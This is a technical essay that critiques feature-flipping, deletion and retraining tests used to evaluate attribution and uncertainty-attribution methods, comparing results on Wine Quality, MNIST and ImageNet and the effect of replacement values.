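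The paper concludes that dropconnect improves faithfulness, but this is hard to establish from these scores because changing from dropout to dropconnect also changes the output that the test tracks. In the wine network, dropconnect affects only the weights between the last 50 neurons and the prediction. If those neurons have activations *h*ⱼ and weights *w*ⱼ, then *s*² is proportional to the sum of *w*ⱼ²*h*ⱼ². Dropout in every layer produces a more complicated quantity. These two quantities may respond differently to the same altered wine, however good the attributions are.

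The contrast between the datasets is clearest in the reliability statistics.

| | Wine Quality | MNIST |
|---|---|---|
| Inter-method reliability | 0.821 | 0.036 |
| Ranking consistency | 0.845 | 0.261 |
| Average coefficient of variation | 0.166 | 1.200 |

Schiller and colleagues computed these statistics for eight metrics, covering properties such as faithfulness, repeatability and simplicity. Feature flipping had the highest inter-method reliability on Wine Quality and the lowest on MNIST. On MNIST, the standard deviation of its scores was larger than their mean. Since the area can't be negative, a minority of digits must have scored far above the mean.

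### The wine ranking was an easy one

The covariance method requires an attribution method that gives the same result every time. The versions of SHAP and LIME used on the wines rely on random sampling, so their attributions differ between passes even if the model's prediction doesn't. Schiller and colleagues included them on purpose, because a good metric should rank them low.

Another of their tests shows how badly LIME and SHAP suited the task. They recomputed each uncertainty attribution with different random seeds and correlated the resulting feature rankings. The correlation was at least 0.96 for LRP and the two gradient-based methods, but only about 0.12 for LIME. For SHAP it was 0.005 with dropout and 0.014 with dropconnect, so its ranking was close to random. SHAP's scores were also nearly equal across the 11 features, as we would expect if they mostly measured its own sampling noise.

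This gives us a rough idea of how a random ordering would score, which the experiment otherwise lacks. With dropout, SHAP scored 1.219, so removing wine features in an almost arbitrary order left uncertainty higher, on average, than it was at the start. The high scores on Wine Quality therefore can't be due mainly to poor attributions. LRP's score of 1.115 was only 9% lower than SHAP's. With dropconnect, the best method beat SHAP by 5%. Schiller and colleagues acknowledge that feature flipping penalised SHAP and LIME only slightly.

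The penalty was small but consistent, and that alone could produce a high ranking consistency. The paper defines an uncertainty attribution method as an attribution method combined with dropout or dropconnect, which makes ten methods on the wines. Their average scores form four groups:

- LRP and the gradient-based methods with dropconnect, at about 0.90;
- SHAP and LIME with dropconnect, at about 0.94;
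- LRP and the gradient-based methods with dropout, at about 1.12;
- SHAP and LIME with dropout, at about 1.21.

A metric that put these groups in the same order for every wine but shuffled the methods within each group at random would have a ranking consistency of 0.94, higher than the 0.845 the paper reports. If the paper computed the statistic separately for dropout and dropconnect, a metric that could only separate SHAP and LIME from the rest would still reach 0.75. The wine result is therefore compatible with a metric that can't distinguish between LRP, Integrated Gradients and Input × Gradient. The average scores of these three differ by less than 0.01 with either source of uncertainty.

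The attribution methods were harder to tell apart on MNIST. Schiller and colleagues left out LIME and Shapley value sampling there because they required too much computation, and the remaining four methods nearly tied. With dropout, their averages differ by only 0.004. A coefficient of variation of 1.2 implies a standard deviation of about 0.9, so the standard error of each average over 500 digits is roughly 0.04, ten times the difference between the best and worst methods. The order of the four is therefore mostly noise, and no metric could reproduce it reliably from one digit to the next.

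The near-tie only partly explains the MNIST results. Dropconnect's average on MNIST was about a third lower than dropout's. If it had scored lower on every digit, ranking consistency across the eight combinations would have been about 0.76 even with the attribution methods in random order. The reported value is 0.261, so dropconnect's advantage must have disappeared or reversed on many digits. A tie between averages also doesn't explain why the scores varied so much between digits.

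### Do small starting values inflate the scores?

Schiller and colleagues' first explanation is that the wine data contain simple patterns, so the predictions vary little and *s*² starts low. A small change during removal is then large in relative terms, which inflates the score.

For example, suppose that removal raises *s*² from 0.0001 to 0.0004 on an easy digit and lowers it from 0.04 to 0.02 on a hard one. The total uncertainty of the two digits falls by almost half, but the ratios are 4 and 0.5, and their average of 2.25 would suggest that uncertainty more than doubled. The easy digit dominates the average even though its uncertainty is negligible both before and after removal.

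This explanation applies only if the curve is relative to its starting value. Bley and colleagues refer to relative changes in their discussion, but their description of the procedure doesn't mention dividing by the starting *s*². The variance of a probability can't exceed 0.25, so the average height of an unscaled curve can't either. The MNIST scores range from 0.490 to 0.749, so the curves seem to have been rescaled in some way. All the paper's scores are below 1, which is consistent with dividing by the starting value but doesn't prove it.

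Low variance does not fully explain the wine scores. If *s*² were equally low for the original and altered wines, the ratio would stay near 1. For the ratio to rise, *s*² must be higher for the altered wines. Small starting values should also make the scores uneven, because they inflate them much more for some inputs than for others, but the coefficient of variation on Wine Quality was only 0.166.

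The explanation fits the spread on MNIST better. Most digits are easy to read, and if a network assigns a probability near 1 on every pass, its predictions have almost no variance. If the average probability is 0.99, the variance can't be more than about 0.01. If blurring brings the average down to 0.5, the limit rises to 0.25. A few clear digits could therefore show very large relative increases in variance.

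But the inter-method reliability counts against this account. All attribution methods start from the same digit and the same network, so a very small starting *s*² should inflate every method's score on that digit. Inter-method reliability should then be high, but it was 0.036. The account is consistent with this result only if something else varied between methods, such as a fresh estimate of *s*² for each one.

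An earlier study took several precautions against small starting values. In *Gradient Based Uncertainty Attribution for Explainable Bayesian Deep Learning* (2023), Wang, Joshi and colleagues blurred pixels in order of their contribution to epistemic uncertainty, the part of a model's uncertainty that more training data could reduce. Their score is the uncertainty reduction rate. With *U* for uncertainty and *x*ᵢ for image *x* after blurring its top *i* pixels, it is

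$$\mathrm{URR}(t)=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\max_{i\le t}\left(1-\frac{U(x_i)}{U(x)}\right)$$

The formula divides by the starting uncertainty, but it keeps the largest reduction so far, so later increases in uncertainty don't count. The supplement to the 2023 paper describes three further precautions. Wang and colleagues tested only the 100 most uncertain MNIST images, because most of the others had low uncertainty. They chose the blur strength separately for each image to minimize its uncertainty. They also reported medians instead of means, since blurring made some images more uncertain.

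With up to 2% of pixels blurred, the area under their curve on MNIST ranged from 0.603 to 0.816 across eight methods. MNIST can therefore produce clear differences between methods, at least with a more varied set of methods and an ensemble of five separately trained networks. The best method still changed with the maximum percentage of pixels blurred, from FullGrad at 2% to δ-CLUE at 5%. FullGrad combines gradients for the pixels and for the network's bias terms, while δ-CLUE compares the image with a generated version that has lower uncertainty.

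Choosing the most favourable blur and ignoring later increases makes the scores steadier, but it also hides cases in which removing the supposed source of uncertainty raised the uncertainty. Reporting the median is a milder remedy. Another is to average the unscaled curves first and then divide once by the average starting uncertainty, which would give the easy digit in the example almost no weight.

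### Does removal create new uncertainty?

Schiller and colleagues' second explanation is that replacing features can produce out-of-distribution inputs. Such inputs add variation to the network's predictions, so *s*² may rise even though the removed features were sources of uncertainty.

This surely happens to some extent, but it doesn't explain the difference between the two datasets well. The wine experiment used replacement values that were plausible given the remaining measurements, which should keep the altered wines fairly realistic. The MNIST experiment blurred selected pixels and left their neighbours sharp, and no handwritten digit looks like that. If new uncertainty were the main cause of high scores, MNIST should have scored higher, but every MNIST average was below every wine average.

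Classification may have lowered the MNIST scores for an unrelated reason. Suppose blurring destroys a 3 so completely that the network gives "3" a probability near 0 on every pass. The variance of that probability will also be near 0. If the test keeps tracking the original class, the uncertainty curve falls and the attribution gets a good score, although the network may now be undecided among the other nine digits. This can't happen with the wine network, because it predicts an unbounded number.

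The number of features could also matter. Each removal replaces one of 11 measurements on Wine Quality but only one of 784 pixels on MNIST, where blurring a pixel in the blank margin barely changes anything. Two methods can therefore start by removing quite different sets of pixels with little effect on the output, and small chance differences may determine which digits score well.

The two experiments differ in all these respects, so the paper's data can't separate the effects of these differences. It would help to repeat the wine experiment with only LRP and the gradient-based methods, and to add a random ordering on both datasets.

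### The same wines at half the score

Bley and colleagues ran feature flipping on Wine Quality two years earlier and got much lower scores. With dropout, their nine explanation methods scored between 0.489 and 0.644. Two of them closely match methods in the 2026 study, since they use the variance of the LRP or Gradient × Input attributions across dropout passes.

| Uncertainty attribution, with dropout | Bley and colleagues | Schiller and colleagues |
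|---|---|---|
| Variance of LRP attributions | 0.489 | 1.115 |
| Variance of Gradient × Input attributions | 0.532 | 1.124 |

Both studies switched off 10% of neurons and resampled removed values given the remaining features. Their networks differed, with hidden layers of 900, 600 and 300 neurons in the earlier study, but the choice of inputs may matter more. Bley and colleagues used the 100 test inputs with the highest *s*², while Schiller and colleagues drew theirs at random.

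This choice probably matters because resampling turns an unusual wine into a more typical one, which moves its *s*² towards the typical value regardless of the attribution. This is an inference that neither study tested.

| Starting *s*² | *s*² after resampling | Relative to the start |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 2 |

An evaluator who selects the most uncertain inputs will see mostly falling curves, even with a random ordering. An evaluator who selects inputs at random will see some curves fall and others rise. The increases have more effect on the average, because a ratio can't fall below 0 but has no upper limit. Two inputs that start at 0.5 and 2 and both end at 1 have ratios of 2 and 0.5, which average 1.25. More generally, if the final *s*² is an independent draw from the same distribution as the starting value *S*, the expected ratio is

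$$E[S]\,E\!\left[\frac{1}{S}\right]\ge 1$$

and it equals 1 only when *S* never varies.

This account also predicts the high inter-method reliability on Wine Quality, because every method should score lower on wines that start with higher uncertainty. It would also explain why SHAP's nearly random ordering did almost as well as LRP.

Some of the evidence fits this account less well. The low coefficient of variation on Wine Quality means that most randomly chosen wines can't have moved as far as those in the table. With dropconnect, the average scores were below 1, so resampling must have lowered uncertainty slightly overall. The account also assumes that both studies divided by the starting *s*². If they didn't, their scores are on different scales and we can't compare them. An evaluator could test the account by grouping the wines by starting *s*² and plotting the average score of a random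 ordering for each group. If the account is right, the score should fall steadily as the starting *s*² rises.

Bley and colleagues tested seven tabular datasets, including Wine Quality, with ensembles of ten separately trained networks and with dropout. The variance of LRP attributions, which they call CovLRP-diag, had the best average score in both cases.

| Dataset | CovLRP-diag, ensemble | CovLRP-diag, dropout |
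|---|---|---|
| French electricity prices | 0.041 | 0.061 |
| Song release years | 0.141 | 0.124 |
| Seoul bike sharing | 0.302 | 0.594 |
| Temperature forecasts | 0.315 | 0.301 |
| California housing | 0.316 | 0.374 |
| Robot arm (kin8nm) | 0.375 | 0.535 |
| Wine Quality | 0.396 | 0.489 |

With ensembles, even the worst method on electricity prices (0.237) scored better than the best method on Wine Quality (0.396). This may be partly because Bley and colleagues trained on electricity data from 2011 to 2015 and tested on 2016, whereas they split most of the other tables at random. The most uncertain days of 2016 may have been very different from the training data, so replacing their features with ordinary values would have removed nearly all the uncertainty.

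Although the score levels differed almost tenfold, the ranking of methods was fairly stable. CovLRP-diag came first or tied for first in 12 of the 14 combinations of dataset and uncertainty estimate. Sensitivity analysis, which uses only the gradient of *s*², came last in all 14. A metric may still rank methods usefully even if its raw scores can't be compared between datasets, at least among tabular datasets and similar networks, when the methods differ enough.

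Selecting inputs by uncertainty also matters when the test measures changes in predictions. *Uncertainty Gating for Cost-Aware Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that removing the top features according to SHAP changed predictions more on inputs with low epistemic uncertainty than on those with high epistemic uncertainty. The paper concludes that explanations of low-uncertainty inputs are more faithful. Another possible explanation is that predictions on those inputs are more sensitive to the removal of any features. Comparing the results with those from removing features in random order would help tell the two explanations apart.

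### How noisy is *s*² itself?

With dropout, *s*² is only an estimate. A different set of random passes would give a different value for the same input. If the predictions are normally distributed, the relative standard error of the variance is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{K-1}}$$

With the ten passes that Bley and colleagues used, this is 47%. A flipping curve compares several such estimates, and dividing by the first one adds a bias. If the evaluator draws new random passes after each removal, the ratio of two independent estimates averages (*K* − 1)/(*K* − 3), even if the true uncertainty hasn't changed.

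| Passes (*K*) | Relative standard error of *s*² | Average ratio when nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 71% | 2.00 |
| 10 | 47% | 1.29 |
| 30 | 26% | 1.07 |
| 100 | 14% | 1.02 |

With random inputs and ten passes, the noise alone would raise the later part of the curve by 29%. Selecting the most uncertain inputs has the opposite effect, because it favours those whose estimates happened to be too high. If every input had the same true uncertainty of 1, the top 5% by a ten-pass estimate would start at an average of 2.2. Their average would fall to about 1 when measured again with new passes, even with no features removed.

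An evaluator can avoid both effects by switching off the same neurons in every run. The *K* passes then act as a fixed ensemble, and any change in *s*² comes from the altered input. The result still depends on which neurons were switched off. Bley and colleagues' experiments with separately trained networks already used fixed ensembles, and the scores on the most uncertain wines were low there too, so noise from new passes can't be the only reason for low scores on selected inputs.

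The normal formula is probably too optimistic for MNIST. Suppose a network gives the right digit a probability of 0.99 on 19 passes out of 20 and 0.49 on the other. A set of ten passes will miss the low value 60% of the time, and the estimated *s*² will then be exactly 0, so the relative change can't be computed. If the ordinary passes varied slightly, the estimate would be tiny instead of zero, and the relative change could be enormous.

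If the 2026 experiment used new passes for each attribution method, this could explain why scores on MNIST varied so widely and why a digit that scored high with one method often didn't with another. The paper doesn't state the number of passes or whether the methods shared them. Repeated uncertainty attributions on MNIST were almost identical by cosine similarity and rank correlation, but neither measure changes when all the attributions are scaled by the same factor, so both would miss noise in the overall level of *s*². Repeating the MNIST experiment with shared passes and a much larger *K* would show how much of the variation is due to this noise.

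## How much depends on what replaces a removed feature?

The wine and digit experiments also used different replacement values, and this choice alone can determine which attribution method scores best. *Back to the Baseline* reports deletion scores for more than 15 attribution methods on a single ResNet-50 and over 2,000 ImageNet photographs. Changing only the replacement value substantially changed the ranking of the methods. The replacements included black, the average colour, added noise, shuffled pixels and copies of the image that kept only part of its frequency content.

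### Lost information or a strange input?

A flipping curve mixes the effect of lost information with the model's response to strange inputs. Researchers call the second effect the out-of-distribution problem.

Suppose that covering part of a photograph with grey squares lowers the class probability from 0.9 to 0.3, and that losing the information alone would have lowered it to 0.7. Two thirds of the drop then comes from the grey squares themselves, but the flipping curve shows only the total drop, so it cannot separate their effect from that of the lost information.

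Strange inputs don't always lower a model's output. Qiu, Yang and colleagues (2021), in *Resisting Out-of-Distribution Data Problem in Perturbation of XAI*, cite a digit classifier that was 91% confident in its label for an image of random noise. The effect also differs between attribution methods, because each one removes different pixels and so produces different strange images. This can change how the methods rank as well as their scores.

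An ideal replacement would remove the feature's information and still leave an ordinary input. *Back to the Baseline* measures removal by how far the network's raw class scores shrink, and strangeness by the distance between the altered image and the nearest training image in the network's internal representation. Among the standard replacements, those that removed more information also produced stranger images.

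The problem is worse for insertion, which starts from a fully replaced image. On average, 80% of the insertion score came from out-of-distribution images, while most of the deletion score came from fairly ordinary ones. Insertion rankings changed less with the replacement value, but this doesn't show that they are reliable, because a method can score well by restoring whichever pixels bring the image back into distribution soonest.

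### What each replacement assumes

Replacing a feature with zero is neutral only if zero means the feature is absent. In a photograph, zero means black, or the average colour if the evaluator has centred the pixel values. Replacing a feature that is already zero changes nothing. The background is zero in the usual encoding of MNIST, so an attribution gets no credit for correctly marking the blank area to the left of a 3 as relevant. The original test avoids this problem by switching pixels between black and white.

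Replacing a removed feature with its mean assumes that an average value is uninformative. If the feature is already close to average, the replacement barely changes the input, so the test can miss the feature's importance. In a table, the mean may also be a value the feature can't take, such as 0.3 in a yes/no column. In photographs, using the mean produces flat patches, which can push a network towards particular classes. Blücher and colleagues give "checkerboard" as an example.

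Random noise rarely matches the original value, but it adds sharp texture that the image didn't have. The evaluator also needs several draws to average out the randomness. Some evaluators add noise to the original value instead of replacing it, which leaves the value partly visible. In a linear model, zero-mean noise added this way leaves the average output unchanged, so every attribution gets the same expected score. Evaluators can also copy values from a random training example. Each value is then realistic by itself but may not fit its surroundings.

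Blurring works as a way to remove information only if the information is in the fine detail. It removes lettering and the texture of fur, but leaves large shapes and the colour of the sky.

Inpainting fills the removed region with plausible content generated from the surrounding pixels, so it fails to remove evidence that the surroundings also contain. *Back to the Baseline* describes a network that recognises huskies by the snow behind them. A good attribution ranks the snow first, but inpainting replaces the snow with more snow. The network's output for husky stays high, so the correct attribution gets a poor score.

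The quality of the filling also varies. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) compares four generative models for explaining a seal detector. Two often produced unrealistic or incomplete fillings, and a third was inconsistent. The researchers chose the fourth, Stable Diffusion, by eye. However, Qiu and colleagues point out that an image can look plausible to a person and still be out-of-distribution. Generative models are slow, which is one reason the ROAD benchmark uses a simple formula to fill each removed pixel from its neighbours.

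For tables, the main difficulty is correlated columns. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) notes that replacing a feature with zero, the mean, noise or an independently resampled value can create inputs that never occur, and describes sampling the feature given the others as one way to reduce the problem. But this sampling can hide a feature's effect on the model. Suppose a table gives each day's temperature in both Celsius and Fahrenheit, and the model uses only the Celsius column. Sampling Celsius given Fahrenheit restores the original value, so the model's output doesn't change.

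- Replacing 30 °C with the average of 12 °C, while leaving 86 °F in place, creates an impossible day. The output changes, which correctly shows that the model uses the Celsius column, but the size of the change depends on how the model treats impossible rows.
- Sampling the Celsius value given the Fahrenheit one gives 30 °C again. The output doesn't change until both columns have gone, so an attribution that ranks the unused Fahrenheit column first scores the same as one that ranks Celsius first.

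Real tables contain milder cases, such as alcohol and density in the wine data. Independent replacement is better for finding which columns the model uses, while conditional sampling is better for finding which ones hold information that the others lack.

To try to get around these difficulties, Qiu and colleagues multiply each output by a score for how closely the altered image resembles the training data. They designed this weighting for attribution methods that perturb the input, and they propose a similar correction for the faithfulness test. But if an evaluator simply multiplied a deletion curve by this score, images less like the training data would lower the curve and make the attributions that produced them look better.

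*Back to the Baseline* proposes optimising a replacement image for each network so that the activations entering the last layer are close to zero. This image achieved a better trade-off than the standard replacements. But the trade-off measures use the same network's class scores and internal representation, which gave an advantage to an image designed around that network's activations. Using a different image for each network also complicates comparisons between networks.

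### One model, two winners

Rankings can depend on the replacement even when there is no out-of-distribution problem. For example, a model might add up three features, A, B and C.

| | A | B | C | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Input to explain | 6 | 3 | 1 | 10 |
| Dataset mean | 6 | 1 | 0 | 7 |

Integrated Gradients needs a reference input. It gives features A, B and C scores of 6, 3 and 1 when the reference is zero, and 0, 2 and 1 when the reference is the dataset mean. The next table shows the flipping curves for both attributions when the most relevant features are removed first. The areas under the curves are relative to the starting output, and lower is better.

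| Reference | Order of removal | Output, zero replacement | Area | Output, mean replacement | Area |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | A, B, C | 10, 4, 1, 0 | **0.333** | 10, 10, 8, 7 | 0.883 |
| Mean | B, C, A | 10, 7, 6, 0 | 0.600 | 10, 8, 7, 7 | **0.783** |

Each attribution scores higher when the evaluator replaces removed features with values from the reference that attribution uses. Neither is wrong, because A accounts for most of the difference between this input and an all-zero input, but none of the difference between this input and an average one.

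*Back to the Baseline* proves a similar result for all linear models. Gradient × Input, Integrated Gradients, occlusion and RISE all give the best order when the replacement is zero. The paper also concludes that the plain gradient is best when the evaluator adds random values between 0 and 1, but the sign is wrong. These values raise a feature by 0.5 on average, so removing the features with the largest weights first raises the output fastest. The conclusion about the gradient holds if the replacement lowers every feature by the same amount.

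Blücher and colleagues found an advantage in a real network when the attribution and the test used the same replacement. They computed Shapley values with four different replacements and tested each version with all four. The version that used the same replacement as the test had the largest gap between the LeRF and MoRF curves in three of the tests, and was within 0.002 of the best in the fourth. A mismatch reduced the gap by as much as 0.07, but mismatched Shapley values still beat every other kind of attribution they tried.

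### Forty ways to remove a feature

The main experiment of Blücher and colleagues compared 40 set-ups on 100 random ImageNet images. They combined five replacements, four patch sizes (from 25 to 5,000 patches per image) and two ResNet-50 networks with different training. The replacements were:

- the mean colour of the dataset;
- patches from a random training image;
- a single colour picked from the image itself;
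- a classical inpainting algorithm that extends the surrounding pixels;
- inpainting by a diffusion model, a modern image generator.

Ranking six attribution methods and a random ordering in each of the 40 set-ups produced 17 different rankings with MoRF removal and 23 with LeRF removal. Integrated Gradients, for example, could rank first or last among three common methods.

| Replacement | Removal order | First | Second | Third |
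|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training image | MoRF | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Gradient size |
| Training image | LeRF | LRP | Gradient size | Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion | MoRF | LRP | Gradient size | Integrated Gradients |
| Diffusion | LeRF | Integrated Gradients | LRP | Gradient size |

To judge the set-ups themselves, Blücher and colleagues introduced the reference-out-of-model-scope score, or R-OMS. The evaluator removes patches in random order, tracks the probability of the originally predicted class, and averages the area under the curve:

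$$\text{R-OMS}=E_{\pi}\left[\mathrm{AUC}(\pi)\right]$$

where π is a random order of removal. A high score means that the network still recognises the original class after losing many random patches, which Blücher and colleagues take as a sign that the altered images are reliable. No attribution method is involved.

The choice of replacement affected R-OMS more than any other factor, typically changing the score by 0.188, compared with 0.074 for the number of patches, 0.055 for the network and 0.037 for the shape of the patches. Diffusion gave the highest scores, and patches from training images gave low ones. The mean colour did badly with the standard ResNet-50 but well with the other version, which had apparently learned to ignore flat patches because its training images were heavily altered. A person can't tell just by looking at an altered image how much it differs from the images a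 particular network was trained on.

R-OMS has a weakness as a measure of reliability, because a high score can mean that the altered images are realistic or that the information meant to be removed is still there. A replacement that changes nothing would score almost perfectly, and so might one that fills a removed patch of snow with more snow.

R-OMS was still useful for sorting the results. MoRF rankings agreed closely when R-OMS was high. When it was low, random orderings beat established attribution methods in both removal orders. LeRF rankings were most consistent at medium R-OMS.

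R-OMS also limits how far an attribution can improve on a random ordering. If R-OMS is 0.2, a perfect attribution can lower the MoRF area by at most 0.2, but it can raise the LeRF area by up to 0.8. If R-OMS is 0.8, the limits are reversed. One removal order therefore has little room to separate good methods from bad ones whenever the other has plenty. Adding the two improvements removes R-OMS from the score:

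$$(\text{R-OMS}-\mathrm{MoRF})+(\mathrm{LeRF}-\text{R-OMS})=\mathrm{LeRF}-\mathrm{MoRF}$$

The symmetric relevance gain is the gap between the MoRF and LeRF curves. When methods were ranked by this gap, the 40 set-ups gave only seven different rankings, and the remaining disagreements were between neighbouring methods low in the ranking. The scores also varied less across the set-ups. The variance of LRP's score was 0.0005 for the gap, compared with 0.0110 for the MoRF improvement and 0.0128 for the LeRF improvement.

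### What the gap cannot cancel

*Faithfulness to Refusal* (2026) uses the gap between the two removal orders to test methods that select important neurons in a language model. It removes neurons by setting rows of weights to zero. The paper argues that the general disruption from zeroing is the same in both orders and so cancels, leaving only the damage that depends on which rows are zeroed. As a check, it shows that random selections have a gap near zero or negative.

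But removing some features can do more damage than removing others for reasons unrelated to their importance. If an evaluator replaces pixels with black, for example, removing a bright pixel changes the image more than removing a dark one, and creates sharper edges. An attribution that ranked pixels by brightness could then have a steep MoRF curve and a flat LeRF curve, with a large gap between them. Testing a random ordering wouldn't reveal the problem, because it has no relation to brightness.

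The gap also can't settle what an attribution should be relative to. In the three-feature example, the winner still changes with the replacement.

| Reference | Gap, zero replacement | Gap, mean replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | **0.333** | −0.067 |
| Mean | −0.200 | **0.133** |

*Back to the Baseline* tested the symmetric relevance gain with ten replacements and twelve attribution methods, and found its rankings as unstable as those from deletion and insertion. It suggests that Blücher and colleagues saw more agreement because they had left out the replacements that remove the most information. The number of methods may also matter, since with twelve methods there are many more pairs with close scores that could switch order than with six. The symmetric relevance gain probably does reduce disagreement between replacements, but an evaluator can't assume that one replacement that takes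 little compute will give the same ranking as the others. Researchers have nonetheless begun to use the measure beyond images. For example, Lan, Xu and colleagues (2025) applied it to words in language model prompts in *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation*.

### Three methods that kept their order

Møller and colleagues ran a similar check with ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. They measured the insertion score minus the deletion score for three attribution methods, using the same replacement in both tests. A higher difference is better.

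| Replacement | Ra-NEM | RISE | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.466 | 0.267 | 0.191 |
| Noise | 0.429 | 0.266 | 0.138 |
| Blur | 0.261 | 0.198 | 0.160 |

Møller and colleagues trained a network, Ra-NEM, to produce feature rankings that do well on feature-flipping tests. Its score fell by 44% when removed features were replaced with blurred values instead of zeros, but the order of the three methods compared never changed. Møller and colleagues conclude that the ranking of methods appears stable.

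This is weak evidence that rankings are stable in general. With noise, neighbouring methods were at least 0.128 apart, so a different replacement would have had to change the scores a lot to reverse their order. With blur, RISE led Integrated Gradients by only 0.038. In the paper's full comparison on ConvNeXt, six of the nine methods scored between 0.25 and 0.33, so a shift much smaller than those in the table could reorder them.

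The ranking also reverses in the full comparison, where Møller and colleagues followed the common practice of using blur for insertion and zero for deletion. Integrated Gradients beat RISE by 0.332 to 0.253. If both comparisons used the same images and settings, subtracting the blur-only score from this mixed score gives the drop in deletion area from using zero instead of blur. The drop is 0.172 for Integrated Gradients but only 0.055 for RISE, so replacing pixels with zero rather than blur did much more additional damage when Integrated Gradients chose them.

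Training with the same three replacements doesn't appear to be the main reason for Ra-NEM's lead. A version trained only with noise scored 0.465 on the mixed test, which doesn't use noise, compared with 0.468 for the version trained with all three.

### Changing pixels without removing them

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, avoided large replacements. They first used the network's gradient to raise or lower every pixel value by one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255, in whichever direction should reduce the network's confidence. A person can't see the change, but it often alters the network's prediction. They then restored the original pixels, most relevant first, and measured the area under the probability curve. This is a form of insertion test that starts from an adversarial copy of the image.

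One study ranked 14 attribution methods, an edge detector and a map of random values on each of 15 combinations of dataset and network. A sound test should put the random map last and the edge detector just above it. The study measured agreement between rankings with Kendall's τ, the share of pairs that two rankings put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders.

| Test | Random map last | Edge detector second to last | Average τ |
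|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 2 of 15 | 3 of 15 | 0.236 |
| Insertion, starting from black | 11 of 15 | 4 of 15 | 0.353 |
| Insertion, starting from blur | 12 of 15 | 12 of 15 | 0.432 |
| Adversarial changes | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 0.466 |

Deletion performed so badly that it gave the random map a better average score than GradCAM, a widely used method (0.302 against 0.310, where lower is better).

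The adversarial test's lead in τ over insertion from blur could come entirely from two baselines, the edge detector and the random map. Sixteen maps form 120 pairs, and 29 of those pairs include at least one baseline. If the rankings included both baselines, these 29 pairs always agreed, which would give a τ of 0.24 even if the order of the 14 genuine methods were random. The overall τ of 0.466 would then correspond to about 0.30 among the genuine methods.

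A more basic objection is that the test measures sensitivity rather than the effect of removing a feature. Changing a pixel by one step preserves nearly all its information. In a linear model, a small change of ε in the harmful direction lowers the output by ε times the size of the feature's weight, whatever the feature's value. The three weights in the earlier example are equal, so every ordering would get the same score, even though A contributes six times as much as C relative to zero.

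The results fit this objection. SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, had the highest average score (0.562), followed by the plain gradient (0.544). No other method scored above 0.5. Nieradzik and colleagues conclude that SmoothGrad is the best method currently available, but they also used the gradient to create the changes, which gave gradient-based maps an advantage in predicting which pixels would matter.

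Even a tiny change can produce an image that the network doesn't treat as a normal photograph. Nieradzik and colleagues show that their changes barely affect the overall distribution of pixel values, much like a slight increase in brightness. A brightness increase of that size would hardly affect the network, but these changes often reverse its decision.

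## Does retraining the model make the scores more consistent?

An evaluator can train the model on inputs with missing features, so that altered inputs resemble its training data, instead of looking for a harmless replacement value. This often makes scores more consistent, but some of the best improvements came from methods that don't retrain the model. A retrained model may also use different features from the original model, which is the one the evaluator wanted to explain.

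### Remove and retrain

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, introduced the best-known procedure, remove and retrain (ROAR).

1. Train a network and compute an attribution for every training and test image.
2. In each image, replace the top-ranked share of pixels, such as 30%, with the average colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the altered training images.
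4. Measure its accuracy on the altered test images. Lower accuracy means a better attribution method.

A simple check supports retraining the model. Replacing a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs cut the accuracy of an ordinary ResNet-50 from 76.7% to 0.5%, but a network trained on such images reached 63.5%. Most of the original drop therefore came from unfamiliar inputs rather than lost information.

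They then tested attribution methods on ImageNet, Food-101 and Birdsnap, a collection of bird photographs. The table gives the accuracy (%) of the retrained networks after 90% of the pixels were removed.

| Ranking of pixels | ImageNet | Food-101 | Birdsnap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 63.5 | 68.4 | 38.1 |
| Edge detector | 65.9 | 69.6 | 44.3 |
| Gradient | 66.8 | 78.4 | 56.1 |
| Integrated Gradients | 68.2 | 80.9 | 60.3 |
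| Guided Backpropagation | 70.4 | 75.7 | 59.8 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared | 11.1 | 8.3 | 12.4 |
| VarGrad | 10.4 | 15.7 | 9.2 |

Three common methods did worse than a random ranking. They also failed to beat it at most other removal levels, although Guided Backpropagation narrowly beat it on all three datasets when only 10% of pixels were removed. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did far better. Both compute gradients for 15 noisy copies of the image, then SmoothGrad-Squared averages the squared gradients and VarGrad takes the variance of the gradients.

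The three methods do poorly partly because pixels with strongly negative scores come last in the ranking. These pixels stay in the image, where a new network can learn from them. When Hooker and colleagues squared the scores before ranking, all three methods did slightly better than random.

Retraining didn't remove the variation between datasets either. SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad can use the plain gradient or another method, such as Guided Backpropagation. The gradient versions were best on ImageNet and Food-101, while the Guided Backpropagation versions were best on Birdsnap.

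### What does a retrained network measure?

Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the network they test is not the one that produced the attributions. They argue that if accuracy drops even after retraining, the missing pixels very probably mattered to the original network too. This is reasonable, but pixels may also have mattered to the original network when accuracy doesn't drop. For example, the earlier model uses the Celsius column and ignores the Fahrenheit one. If we remove the Celsius column and retrain, the new model learns to use Fahrenheit and loses no accuracy, so an attribution that correctly identified Celsius as important gets no credit.

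Their own demonstration on artificial data has a similar problem. It uses 16 features, generated as

$$x=\frac{az}{10}+d\eta+\frac{\varepsilon}{10}$$

where the sign of *z* determines the class, *η* is noise shared by all the features, and *ε* is separate noise in each one. Only the first four entries of *a* differ from zero, so only four features contain the signal. Hooker and colleagues removed the other twelve first, as an example of the worst possible ranking. Without retraining, the accuracy of a linear model fell quickly. With retraining, it held until 75% of the features had gone and removal reached the four informative ones.

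They conclude that only ROAR detected the bad ranking, but the original model does use the twelve features. These features contain the shared noise, so the model can give them weights that subtract the noise from the other four. Accuracy dropped fast without retraining because that model relied on them. A retrained model can cancel the noise with the four informative features alone, which is why its accuracy held. ROAR measured what a model could still learn from the data. *GANMEX* (2020) makes this objection in general terms, arguing that the scores reflect how well a method finds the key features of the dataset more than those of a particular model.

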